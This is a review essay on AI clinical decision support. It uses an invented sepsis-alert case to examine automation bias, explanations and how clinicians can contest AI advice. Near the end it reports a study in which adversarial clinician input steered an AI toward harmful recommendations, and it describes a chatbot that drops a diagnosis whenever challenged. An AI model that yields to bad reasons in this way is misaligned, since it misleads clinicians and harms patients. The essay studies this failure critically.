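# Contesting AI advice in clinical decision support and placing it in context: effects on clinicians' trust and professional identity

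## How AI advice reaches a clinician

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as a risk score, a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. The clinician makes the decision and is responsible for it. Clinical decision support includes computerised reminders, ready-made sets of orders for a given condition, summaries of patient data and help with diagnosis, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to administrative and monitoring systems of the 1950s and 1960s, which laid the groundwork for the "expert systems" of the 1970s. These systems, such as MYCIN, applied rules meant to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Later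 systems learned patterns from data, and the newest are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

How common these tools are depends on what one counts. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that 72% of the physicians who answered the question had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 38% in 2023. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered.) Much of that use is reading and paperwork. While 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, only 17% used it to assist with a diagnosis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals surveyed had generative AI, the kind that writes text, inside the patient record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have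 it within a year. Predictive scores have been in hospitals for longer and are more common there, so a doctor who reports using no AI may still work on a ward where a model scores every patient.

### Four forms of advice

The risk score is the form of AI advice that matters most on a hospital ward. A model uses the patient record to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis, delirium or death, and the system may send an alert when the estimate passes a set level. In *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 interview and observation studies of tools that use such tabular data. They found that the tools either caught things that staff might have overlooked or informed a decision that staff were already making.

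Image-reading software marks a suspected nodule on a scan, measures it, or proposes a category for it. The radiologist can look at the same scan and form her own view, which is a useful difference from a risk score, because a clinician cannot directly see a patient's risk of sepsis over the next 48 hours.

Other systems recommend a treatment. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies of tools that included a calculator for blood transfusions, dosing advice for the antibiotic vancomycin and treatment recommendations for sepsis in intensive care. Clinicians seem to prefer recommendations to a score alone. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues collected, clinicians generally welcomed advice on a specific task, such as a drug dose or a laboratory test, but not recommendations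 that were impractical or too finely graded.

With the newest form, the conversational assistant, the clinician types a question or describes a case and a large language model replies in prose. OpenEvidence, a model adapted for clinical use, can summarise the medical literature, draft a list of possible diagnoses and suggest tests or treatments. The output depends on what the clinician types, so some errors start with the question. When Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases, the clinicians mostly used the assistant for simple look-up and confirmation. They would skim a long answer, pick out one cue that agreed with them and move on. This falls short of the "reasoning partner" that enthusiasts for these tools have in mind, though a study of 12 people cannot show how common the habit is.

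Developers now combine these forms by putting language models on top of older predictive models, so that a clinician can ask about a score in ordinary words.

### A patient two days after surgery

The following case is invented. A 67-year-old woman had part of her bowel removed two days ago. In the early evening, the ward's CDSS flags her as at high risk of developing sepsis within 48 hours, displaying a risk of 22%. The nurse who has looked after her all day thinks she looks well. She has walked to the bathroom and is drinking, and her pain is no worse than expected. The junior doctor examines her and agrees. Her heart rate is 104 and her white cell count is raised, but the operation alone could explain both.

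Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by infection, and early identification and treatment are critical. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international treatment guideline, estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, and many survivors have new or worse physical, cognitive and mental health problems. After bowel surgery, the obvious worry is a leak where the surgeon joined the two ends of the bowel, and a patient with an early leak can look well. If the alert is right and the team waits for the patient to look ill, they may lose the hours in which treatment does most good.

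Antibiotics also do harm, which is a reason not to treat everyone who triggers the alert. Hallie Prescott of the University of Michigan, first author of the adult guideline, told CHEST Physician that for a long time the message had been to treat broadly and not miss the likely pathogen. Doctors now recognise that drugs against anaerobic bacteria (those that live without oxygen) also deplete healthy gut bacteria, which studies link to worse outcomes. The guideline's new recommendations include avoiding these drugs when they are unnecessary (HealthDay, 2026). But gut bacteria would be the most likely cause of any infection after bowel surgery, so a doctor who treats this patient will probably want to cover them. The main way to avoid the harm is therefore not to treat her if she has no infection. A false alarm also leads to blood tests and perhaps a scan, and takes up an hour of a nurse's attention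 that another patient needed.

Two people who have seen the patient therefore disagree with software that has only her record. Can they understand how it arrived at 22%, contest the figure if they have grounds to, and put it in the context of this patient and this ward? How does working with such advice over many shifts affect their trust in the system and their professional identity, their sense of what makes them a doctor or a nurse? The junior doctor is also still in training, and AI can teach and assess trainees. What holds for advice about a patient may not hold for an AI judgement of him.

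### From the record to the bedside

The system starts with what is in the record, such as the patient's age, her operation, the vital signs the nurse entered at four o'clock and the morning's blood results. The model receives no information about her walk to the bathroom. It also has no result for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, because nobody ordered the test. Software often fills such a gap with a typical value, and the resulting score looks the same as one based on complete data. The FDA recommends that the output show missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs so that the clinician can take them into account when judging the advice.

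A model then turns the values into a score. Its developers fitted it to the records of earlier patients, some of whom later developed sepsis, and the score reflects how often patients with similar values did so. A clinician could dispute the advice at this point without knowing anything particular about this patient. If the earlier patients came mostly from medical wards, for example, a fast heart rate and a raised white cell count would have meant something different in them than they do two days after an operation. The FDA asks developers to describe their data and validation studies in plain language, partly so that clinicians can check whether the data represent the patients they treat.

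The number is easy to misread. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match what later happens, about 22 of every 100 patients with this score develop sepsis within 48 hours and 78 do not. This patient can therefore be at high risk and still look well. She may be one of the 78, and the figure would still be correct for the group. Clinicians in five of the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed doubted that percentages were useful for an individual patient. One emergency physician said of a sepsis score that "most of us ignore it", because it had not helped in deciding what to do next.

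Someone at the hospital or the vendor has chosen what the nurse sees on the screen. This patient triggers an alarm if the alert threshold is 20%, but not if it is 25%, in which case nobody discusses sepsis that evening. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also causes more false alarms. In one of the reviewed studies, three risk tiers replaced the percentages soon after launch, and clinicians found the tiers easier to act on. The screen may also show an explanation, such as the values that most affected the score.

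Next the nurse and the doctor have to judge the advice, and the time they have matters a good deal. US law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, but only if (among other conditions) a clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A score that predicts future heart attacks and strokes can therefore be exempt, but not if it predicts them for the next 24 hours. Sepsis alerts are still regulated as devices, according to an overview of the guidance by CITI Program, which provides training for researchers. Yet wards expect clinicians to check this kind of advice on the spot every day. The invented case allows more time. Its 48-hour window lets the junior doctor examine the patient and read her chart, but hardly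 leaves time to read a validation study.

A clinician's response to the advice need not be a plain yes or no. Besides starting antibiotics or doing nothing, the clinician could order a lactate test, ask for hourly observations and have a senior colleague see the patient. Parsons and colleagues found that clinicians often responded to a prediction they did not believe by ordering another test or seeking a second opinion. They therefore argue against the assumption that advice is worthless when clinicians disregard it.

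The clinician's response to an alert goes into the patient's record, which supplies the data for the next score. The record is also used to judge whether the alert was useful, but treatment makes this hard to determine. If the doctor gives antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the alert prevented sepsis or was a false alarm.

### Automation bias and override

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, when a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. It adds that urgency makes the bias worse. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines commission more narrowly, as following wrong advice despite having clinical information that contradicts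 it. The junior doctor's error would meet even the narrower definition if he prescribed antibiotics because of the flag, although his own examination contradicted it, and the patient turned out to have no infection.

An error of omission could occur if the same woman had a score of 6% and a leak that had begun to show. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating these systems, describes a tendency to treat a low score or the absence of an alert as reassurance. The nurse might then call the doctor at ten o'clock instead of eight because the system had flagged nothing. Such errors are probably harder to count than errors of commission because they leave no alert to audit.

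The effect can be large under experimental conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, highlights a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

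| Experience of the reader | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages can't be assumed to hold on a ward, because the researchers chose the error rate of 12 in 40 and the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The study does establish that experts who could see the evidence for themselves still moved towards a wrong answer because they thought a machine had given it.

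A clinician overrides a recommendation by acting against it, with or without giving reasons. An override can be right or wrong, just as following the advice can. If the junior doctor examines the patient, decides that the operation explains her heart rate and does not give antibiotics, he has overridden the alert. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* lists safeguards that researchers recommend, including a stated rationale for each override, regular audits and an independent second check for high-risk decisions. But a written rationale achieves little if nobody reads it. Besides the freedom to override, contestability requires that someone consider the challenge and that the challenge can affect the result.

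Overrides can also become automatic. *Deciding with the machine*, a paper on clinical judgement in nursing, describes a ward nurse who gets her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she has examined and found stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses it by reflex, a pattern clinicians call alert fatigue. Her click and the junior doctor's considered decision would look identical in the hospital's log unless one of them had written down a reason.

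## What it takes to understand an AI recommendation

To give a good written reason for overriding the sepsis alert, the junior doctor has to understand something about the advice. There are at least four kinds of understanding here, and he could have any one of them without the others.

A doctor might know how a model works. Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, calls a model interpretable if people can inspect its inner workings and follow how it gets from data to decision, as they can with a decision tree. People can't do this with a deep neural network, though they can often describe in general terms how it works. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis.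 The model finds the earlier patients who most resemble the current one, estimates the risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. A doctor can quickly understand this method and still not know why the model recommends more fluid for a particular patient.

Knowing why the model gave this output is a separate matter. For the woman on the ward, it means knowing which values in her record raised her score to 22%.

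The doctor could also know how often the model is right without knowing how it works. For that, he would need to know how many patients with a score like hers later developed sepsis, and how many cases the alert missed.

Lastly, a doctor could know when the model fails, which good average results can hide. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their model on the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that following it would have led to better outcomes overall than the clinicians' decisions did. In patients with abnormal values in several organ systems, the advantage disappeared, and the model may even have done worse than the clinicians. The same happened where the reasonable treatments varied widely. Severe illness alone made no clear difference. A doctor who knew only the average would have no reason to take extra care with the model's advice on complicated patients, the ones clinicians most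 want help with.

### Four types of explanation

The explanations a CDSS shows are mostly about why it gave a particular output. The common types would look quite different from one another in the invented case.

Feature attribution shows how much each item of the patient's data contributed to the result. Suppose the average patient on this ward has a score of 8%. The screen might show that her heart rate added 6 percentage points, her white cell count 5, the type of operation 4 and her age 2, while her normal temperature subtracted 3, for a total of 22%. The doctor now knows that half of her score comes from her heart rate and white cell count, which he had already attributed to the operation, but he still doesn't know whether that explanation is right.

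A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The sepsis score uses no image, so this method does not apply to it. If the team sent the patient for a scan and image-reading software flagged a possible leak, the map might show a red patch around the place where the surgeon joined the bowel.

Counterfactual explanations describe how the output would change if the data were different. With a heart rate of 88, for instance, her score would have been 16%, below the ward's alert threshold of 20%. This is not treatment advice, because a drug that slowed her heart would lower the score without treating a leak.

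A language model can write a rationale in prose, for example that a fast heart rate and a raised white cell count two days after bowel surgery could indicate an early leak, and that a lactate test would help. This is the easiest type of explanation to read and the closest to what a colleague would say. But where a hospital has added a language model to an older risk score, the older model calculated the 22% and the language model wrote the paragraph. The paragraph may give a sensible explanation of why such a patient could have sepsis without describing that calculation.

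### The argument that explanations expose errors

Developers and regulators have several reasons to want explanations, but the one that matters most for safety is that a clinician who sees the reasons can spot bad advice. The argument needs three premises:

1. The explanation reflects what the model did.
2. The clinician can read the explanation correctly.
3. The explanation looks different when the advice is wrong.

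If all three hold, clinicians who see explanations should reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

Whether an explanation reflects the model depends on how the developers produced the explanation. For a complex model, they often build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and take the explanation from the second. Gerdes cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that such explanations "must be wrong" to some extent, because a perfect imitation would be the same model. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, replies that science uses many helpful simplifications. The ideal gas law doesn't describe any real gas exactly, but it helps people understand how gases behave.

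This is a fair reply to the claim that an approximate explanation is no explanation, but it is less reassuring on a ward. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, whereas a doctor looking at a list of weights cannot tell whether the approximation no longer matches the model for this patient. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of validated scientific models. Rudin would avoid the problem by building interpretable models instead, and she disputes that this always reduces accuracy. That seems realistic for a sepsis score calculated from a table of numbers, but much less so for a model that reads scans or writes prose.

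The explanation can also be hard to interpret. The red patch on the scan could be a response to gas, fluid or the surgeon's metal staples, and the map does not show which. Critics of heat maps call this the interpretability gap. As Holm notes, people tend to confirm what they already see, so a radiologist will probably assume that the software responded to whatever she herself finds suspicious. She would then take the map as confirmation of her judgement, when it ought to be a test of it. Text that names the feature can narrow the gap if it is accurate.

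The premise that explanations look different when the advice is wrong is the weakest of the three. If the patient has a leak, the screen lists her heart rate and white cell count at the top. If she has no infection and the operation explains both findings, the screen shows the same list with the same weights, because the record contains the same data. A clinician can't tell the two cases apart from an explanation calculated from that record alone.

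Some errors do change the explanation. If the nurse had typed 104 for a heart rate of 74, the doctor would see heart rate at the top of the list, feel the patient's pulse and find the mistake. He would also have good reason to doubt the advice if the largest contribution came from something irrelevant, such as the patient's bed number. So explanations should help doctors catch wrong inputs and irrelevant reasons, but they should help much less when the advice is wrong and still medically plausible.

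### Experiments on explanations

In a randomised survey, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked clinicians to diagnose written cases with help from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, JAMA, 2023). Wrong advice from the biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations had no clear effect on their accuracy.

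That survey is one of 45 studies in a scoping review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Each study had at least 30 participants, all health professionals with relevant knowledge. Wrong advice lowered performance in 9 of the 10 studies the reviewers counted on this point. Of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, 5 found an improvement, 6 found no effect and 2 found a decline.

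The detailed findings are a little more favourable to explanations than the totals. In two studies, clinicians trusted the system less when it explained wrong advice, as the argument predicts, but in three others, explanations made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Still, in some studies clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and experts were harder to mislead than novices. Of the 45 studies, 29 concerned images or video, only three used large language models, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

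In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who had no help.

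Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists' improved ability to judge the advice, but the researchers' own figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 only partly fit this explanation.

| What the radiologist saw | Followed: right diagnosis, right explanation | Followed: right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Followed: wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
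| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than a ranked list of diagnoses, which seems to have kept radiologists from looking beyond the options listed. But when both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about as often as they followed a wrong diagnosis given without reasoning (30.4% and 30.6%). When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, 94.0% still followed it, though they should have hesitated if they were checking the reasoning.

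The step-by-step format also produced better advice, with 80% of its diagnoses right, compared with 75% for the plain format. Its advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for correctness, but not when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The study used 20 cases, and the figures for wrong diagnoses rest on at most seven of them in any format, so small differences between those figures mean little.

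A language model can also support its answer with sources, which seem easier to check than reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant called CORA that answers dermatology questions and displays the passages it cites. Forty-six physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

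In 48 decisions, the physician's own answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they judged that no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one source did. A source can discuss the right disease and the right drug without containing evidence for the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

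Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so we can't conclude that the citations caused the physicians to give up their right answers. Physicians who were already half persuaded by CORA's answer may have rated its sources generously. The numbers are also small. But the study does establish that a physician's impression that a source supported the answer was a poor safeguard when the answer was wrong.

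*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in an experiment on how decision-makers use advice that combines several kinds of data. Prose explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations can therefore improve the average result by making people more willing to follow advice that is usually right, without helping them notice when it is wrong.

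### Trials of faulty advice from language models

Two randomised trials measured how physicians respond when a chatbot gives them bad advice and they are free to ignore it. In the earlier one, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six.

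The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the recommendations were flawed, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect of reading a bad recommendation was probably larger.

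The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't fully support its conclusion that the errors degraded performance by inducing automation bias. Physicians with flawed advice lost the help of a correct answer in three cases, which alone would have put them behind the other group even if they had ignored every error. It is therefore unknown how much of the 14-point difference came from harmful advice and how much from missing help. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped a good deal or not at all.

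Conditions on a ward could easily be worse than in the trial, where participants had about 12 minutes for each case. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists extended shifts among the factors that may increase uncritical acceptance of AI advice. But a doctor on a ward can go back to the patient, which isn't possible with a written case.

Physicians also respond to AI advice differently from the general public. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis. Explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Experience gave similar partial protection in Dratsch's mammogram study.

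The most encouraging result comes from an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues with their sepsis model. They gave 228 critical care physicians six complicated cases of a kind the model handled poorly. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw options to avoid. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to protect physicians from bad advice.

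Instead, physicians chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions when shown a single recommendation and in 42.9% when shown options to avoid. Always following the single recommendation would have given an optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar plan, with somewhat more or less fluid or a different level of blood-pressure drugs, and these plans were frequently good. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case.

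This is a kind of error correction, and it came from the physicians' own knowledge of how to treat sepsis. But the physicians also chose the exact recommended plan more often than they would have unaided, and the increase was about the same whether the plan was good or poor. They did not do significantly better than physicians without AI, who chose well in 47.1% of decisions. Adjustment also works best for decisions that are a matter of degree, such as how much fluid to give. A diagnosis of cancer usually has no intermediate answer.

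### Validation instead of explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued roughly that clinicians should stop asking for explanations, because explanations do so little to expose errors. As Holm presents their argument, rigorous validation across diverse populations justifies using a black-box system if there is evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups don't lose out. Holm calls this the Validation View. Its supporters often point out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because randomised trials have shown that they work. London argues along the same lines in *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019). On this view, the junior doctor should ask whether the alert has a good record in patients like his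 and not worry about where the 22% came from.

Holm answers that doctors must often decide together with a patient, and a system's record of accuracy gives them too little to discuss. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque but accurate system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives. Telling her that the system is usually right is not an adequate answer, and without a better one she can hardly make an informed choice. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions. Gerdes, who wants both validation and explanation, thinks the need for explanation depends on the stakes. She considers a black box tolerable for uses like that of a Copenhagen hospital, where a system scores knee arthritis to help sort referrals for scans.

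The answer refutes the claim that validation is always enough. But it defends explanations as something doctors owe their patients, and doesn't change the case for using them to catch errors. It also depends on the explanation being faithful, since a plausible story that has little to do with the model's calculation leaves the patient no better informed. Often, the doctor can give medical reasons of his own. He can tell the woman on the ward that a fast heart rate and a raised white cell count sometimes mean a leak, which is true regardless of how the model calculated 22%.

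A stronger objection to the Validation View seems to be that good overall results can mislead doctors about some patients. The sepsis treatment model looked good overall but lost its advantage in complicated patients. This is an argument for more detailed validation. Hospitals would need to know which patients a system fails for, and clinicians would need to see this when treating one of them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in the later of the two chatbot trials, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a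 red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The cues concerned how often the system is right and when it is likely to be wrong, two kinds of understanding that ordinary explanations leave out. They gave no reasons for any diagnosis. The trial can't show which cue produced the effect, because the same physicians received both. The traffic light may also be less reliable in practice. Other language models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they may share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself, in which case the light would be green despite the error.

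### What better models change

Better models give clinicians less bad advice to catch. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 report of a cluster-randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 outputs from a language model that had raised its red alert about something a clinician had documented. They rated 42 of the outputs as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This error rate of about 4% is far below the 50% in the chatbot trials.

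However, the errors that remain may be harder to spot. An improving model will probably stop making crude mistakes before it stops making plausible ones. In the CORA study, physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers that seemed unsupported but gave in to most of those that seemed supported. If better models mainly eliminate errors that seem unsupported, clinicians will catch a smaller share of the rest.

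A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose clinicians start with the right answer in 1,000 cases. If an older model gives wrong advice in 250 of them and clinicians give up their own answer 35% of the time, as they did overall in the CORA study, the advice causes about 88 new errors. If a better model gives wrong but plausible advice in only 40 cases and clinicians give in 65% of the time, as they did when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, it causes 26. With these numbers, the better model is much safer even though clinicians catch a smaller share of its errors. It would still be safer if they caught none, because that would cause only 40 new errors.

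As models improve, their remaining errors become harder to catch, which is a reason to doubt that a clinician's review will keep adding much protection, particularly if those errors cluster in complicated patients. It is not a reason to prefer worse models. Some people suspect that fluent prose makes the problem worse by sounding more certain than it should, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

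Nobody knows much about how rare errors affect clinicians' attention. A clinician who receives 24 sound recommendations for every bad one has little reason to check carefully and little practice in finding mistakes. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one looked at how decisions with AI changed over time, and it lasted two weeks. The chatbot trials can't measure the effect of rare errors, because their participants could encounter three bad recommendations in six cases.

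## What it means to contest an AI output

Suppose the junior doctor does find something wrong with the sepsis advice. He can withhold the antibiotics, because the decision is his, but that settles only the patient's treatment this evening and doesn't change the advice. The 22% stays on the screen, where the night doctor will see it without his reasons, and the alert may well return when the nurse enters the next set of vital signs.

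An AI output is contestable if a person can challenge it with reasons and have the challenge considered, possibly changing the result. Since a CDSS only gives advice, a successful challenge could change several things. It might correct the score, for instance if someone had mistyped the heart rate. It might leave the score alone but change what the ward does about it, for instance if a consultant agrees to silence the alert until morning. It might also change the system for later patients, for instance if the hospital adjusts the model for people who have just had surgery. Contestability is a matter of degree because a system can allow one of these changes and not the others.

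### Explanation, override, second opinion and appeal

Researchers often justify explanations by saying that people need them to contest decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) points out that very few technical papers then discuss contesting in any detail. The paper also distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone who contests a decision thinks it was wrong, whereas someone who seeks recourse accepts that it was correct and wants to know how to get a different one.

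A counterfactual explanation is mainly useful for recourse, which means finding what to change to get a different output. Knowing that a slower heart rate would have lowered the score gives the doctor no reason to think that 22% is wrong for this patient. Even with a perfect explanation, he may have no grounds for a challenge, and if he does have good grounds, there may be nobody he can take them to.

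An override has an effect but needs no reasons, and nobody has to look at the score again.

A second opinion need not engage with the AI output. The surgeon could examine the patient and find no sign of a leak without having heard of the alert. Her findings may be the best evidence against the score, but someone still has to use them to challenge it. The bioethicist Søren Holm (2024), not the Holm who answered the Validation View, lists effective contestation and a second opinion as separate rights that patients may need, along with a right to refuse AI involvement.

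A formal appeal is one way to contest a decision. It follows a set procedure, and the reviewer has the authority to reverse the decision. An appeal would suit a surgical department that wants the hospital to stop using the model on its patients. It would not help this evening, because the 48 hours would be over before a committee met.

### Hard cases

A junior doctor who clicks a "reject" button to dismiss an alert has overridden the advice. If the software only logs the click in a file that nobody reads, he has not contested it, because he gave no reason and nobody was there to consider one. The system would be somewhat contestable if the software asked for a reason and someone who could change the alert threshold reviewed the reasons every month, though only later patients would benefit.

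The click might also go straight into retraining the model. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, reports proposals to use rejected predictions as a signal for further learning. Such feedback may improve the model, but it isn't contestation, because the click would have an effect without anyone having considered a reason, and a reflexive dismissal would count as much as a considered one.

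A harder case is an objection that changes the record but not the score. The doctor types that the heart rate and white cell count fit the second day after an operation, that the abdomen is soft, and that he will see the patient again at ten. The model doesn't use free text, so the score stays at 22%. He has contested the ward's response to the alert, though not the score, if the night doctor and the surgeon consider the note and adjust their plan, but he has only documented his view if nobody reads it.

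Documenting disagreement with AI advice can affect how clinicians respond to that advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, reports that clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with AI advice, especially if the disagreement was kept in the patient's record. A doctor who expects a lawyer to read an objection may write a better one, or may decide that it is safer to follow the advice.

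The hardest case is a correct challenge that the clinician can't prove. Suppose the nurse is sure, and right, that the woman has no infection, but can say only that the woman doesn't look like the patients who get sick. Contestability can't guarantee that correct challenges succeed, because nobody knows at the time which ones are correct, but it requires someone to treat the nurse's judgement as evidence. A form that accepts only corrections to recorded values would give the nurse no way to object, since all the values are accurate. That would be a serious defect, because tacit and contextual knowledge are a large part of what human reviewers add, according to the literature that Alfrink and colleagues reviewed.

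When nobody can prove a challenge, a sensible response is to look for evidence that would settle it, such as a lactate test. The nurse who raised the challenge has then had an effect, even though nobody has conceded that she is right.

A system can also fail by giving in to anyone who objects. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) combined published case records with input from clinicians, some expert and some adversarial. The input moved the AI toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. A chatbot that drops its diagnosis as soon as a doctor disagrees may feel very contestable, but it is not assessing the challenge if a bad reason works as well as a good one.

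### The origin of the idea

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues named contestability as a design principle in *Designing Contestability* (2017). They were building a tool that scores recorded therapy sessions to assess and train psychotherapists, and they evaluated it with therapists in 2018. Clinicians were therefore the ones who might contest the output, because the software was judging their own work.

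Their reasons, as Alfrink and colleagues summarise them, were that models are and will remain fallible, and that mistakes can harm the person the system judges or whoever has to answer for its performance. People should therefore be able to intervene before a prediction takes effect. For instance, a therapist with an undeserved low score for empathy would want to object before her supervisor acted on it.

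Hirsch and colleagues proposed that developers introduce a system in phases and give expert users an incentive to send feedback, so that its accuracy improves along the way. The system's measures should also be legible, so that users can "unpack aggregate measures, tracing system decision all the way down" (quoted in Ploug and Holm, 2020, *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*). For a therapist, this would mean tracing the overall score to the lines of the transcript that lowered it. Users also need training in what the system can and can't do, so that they don't misread its scores. The system should let them record their disagreement, to protect against bias and misuse.

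Legibility works particularly well for therapy sessions because the therapist can reread her own words and point out that she was quoting the client, and her supervisor can check the same transcript. The sepsis score can also be traced to its source, a heart rate of 104, but the doctor accepts that figure and disputes what it means in a patient who has just had an operation. Neither tracing the score nor explaining it settles that kind of dispute.

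### Explainability as effective contestability

Whereas Hirsch and colleagues had professional users in mind, Ploug and Holm start from the patient and from an ambiguity in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system profiles them. This could mean anything from a statement that a machine used their health data to a full scientific account of why the diagnosis fits best.

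Ploug and Holm find a better standard for explanations in Article 22 of the GDPR. Where the law permits an automated decision, it protects the person's right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". An explanation should therefore be good enough to let the person contest the decision. They add that a right merely to say "I disagree" is empty, so the person must be able to contest the decision effectively. How much to explain then depends on what someone would need to know to object, which is a more manageable question.

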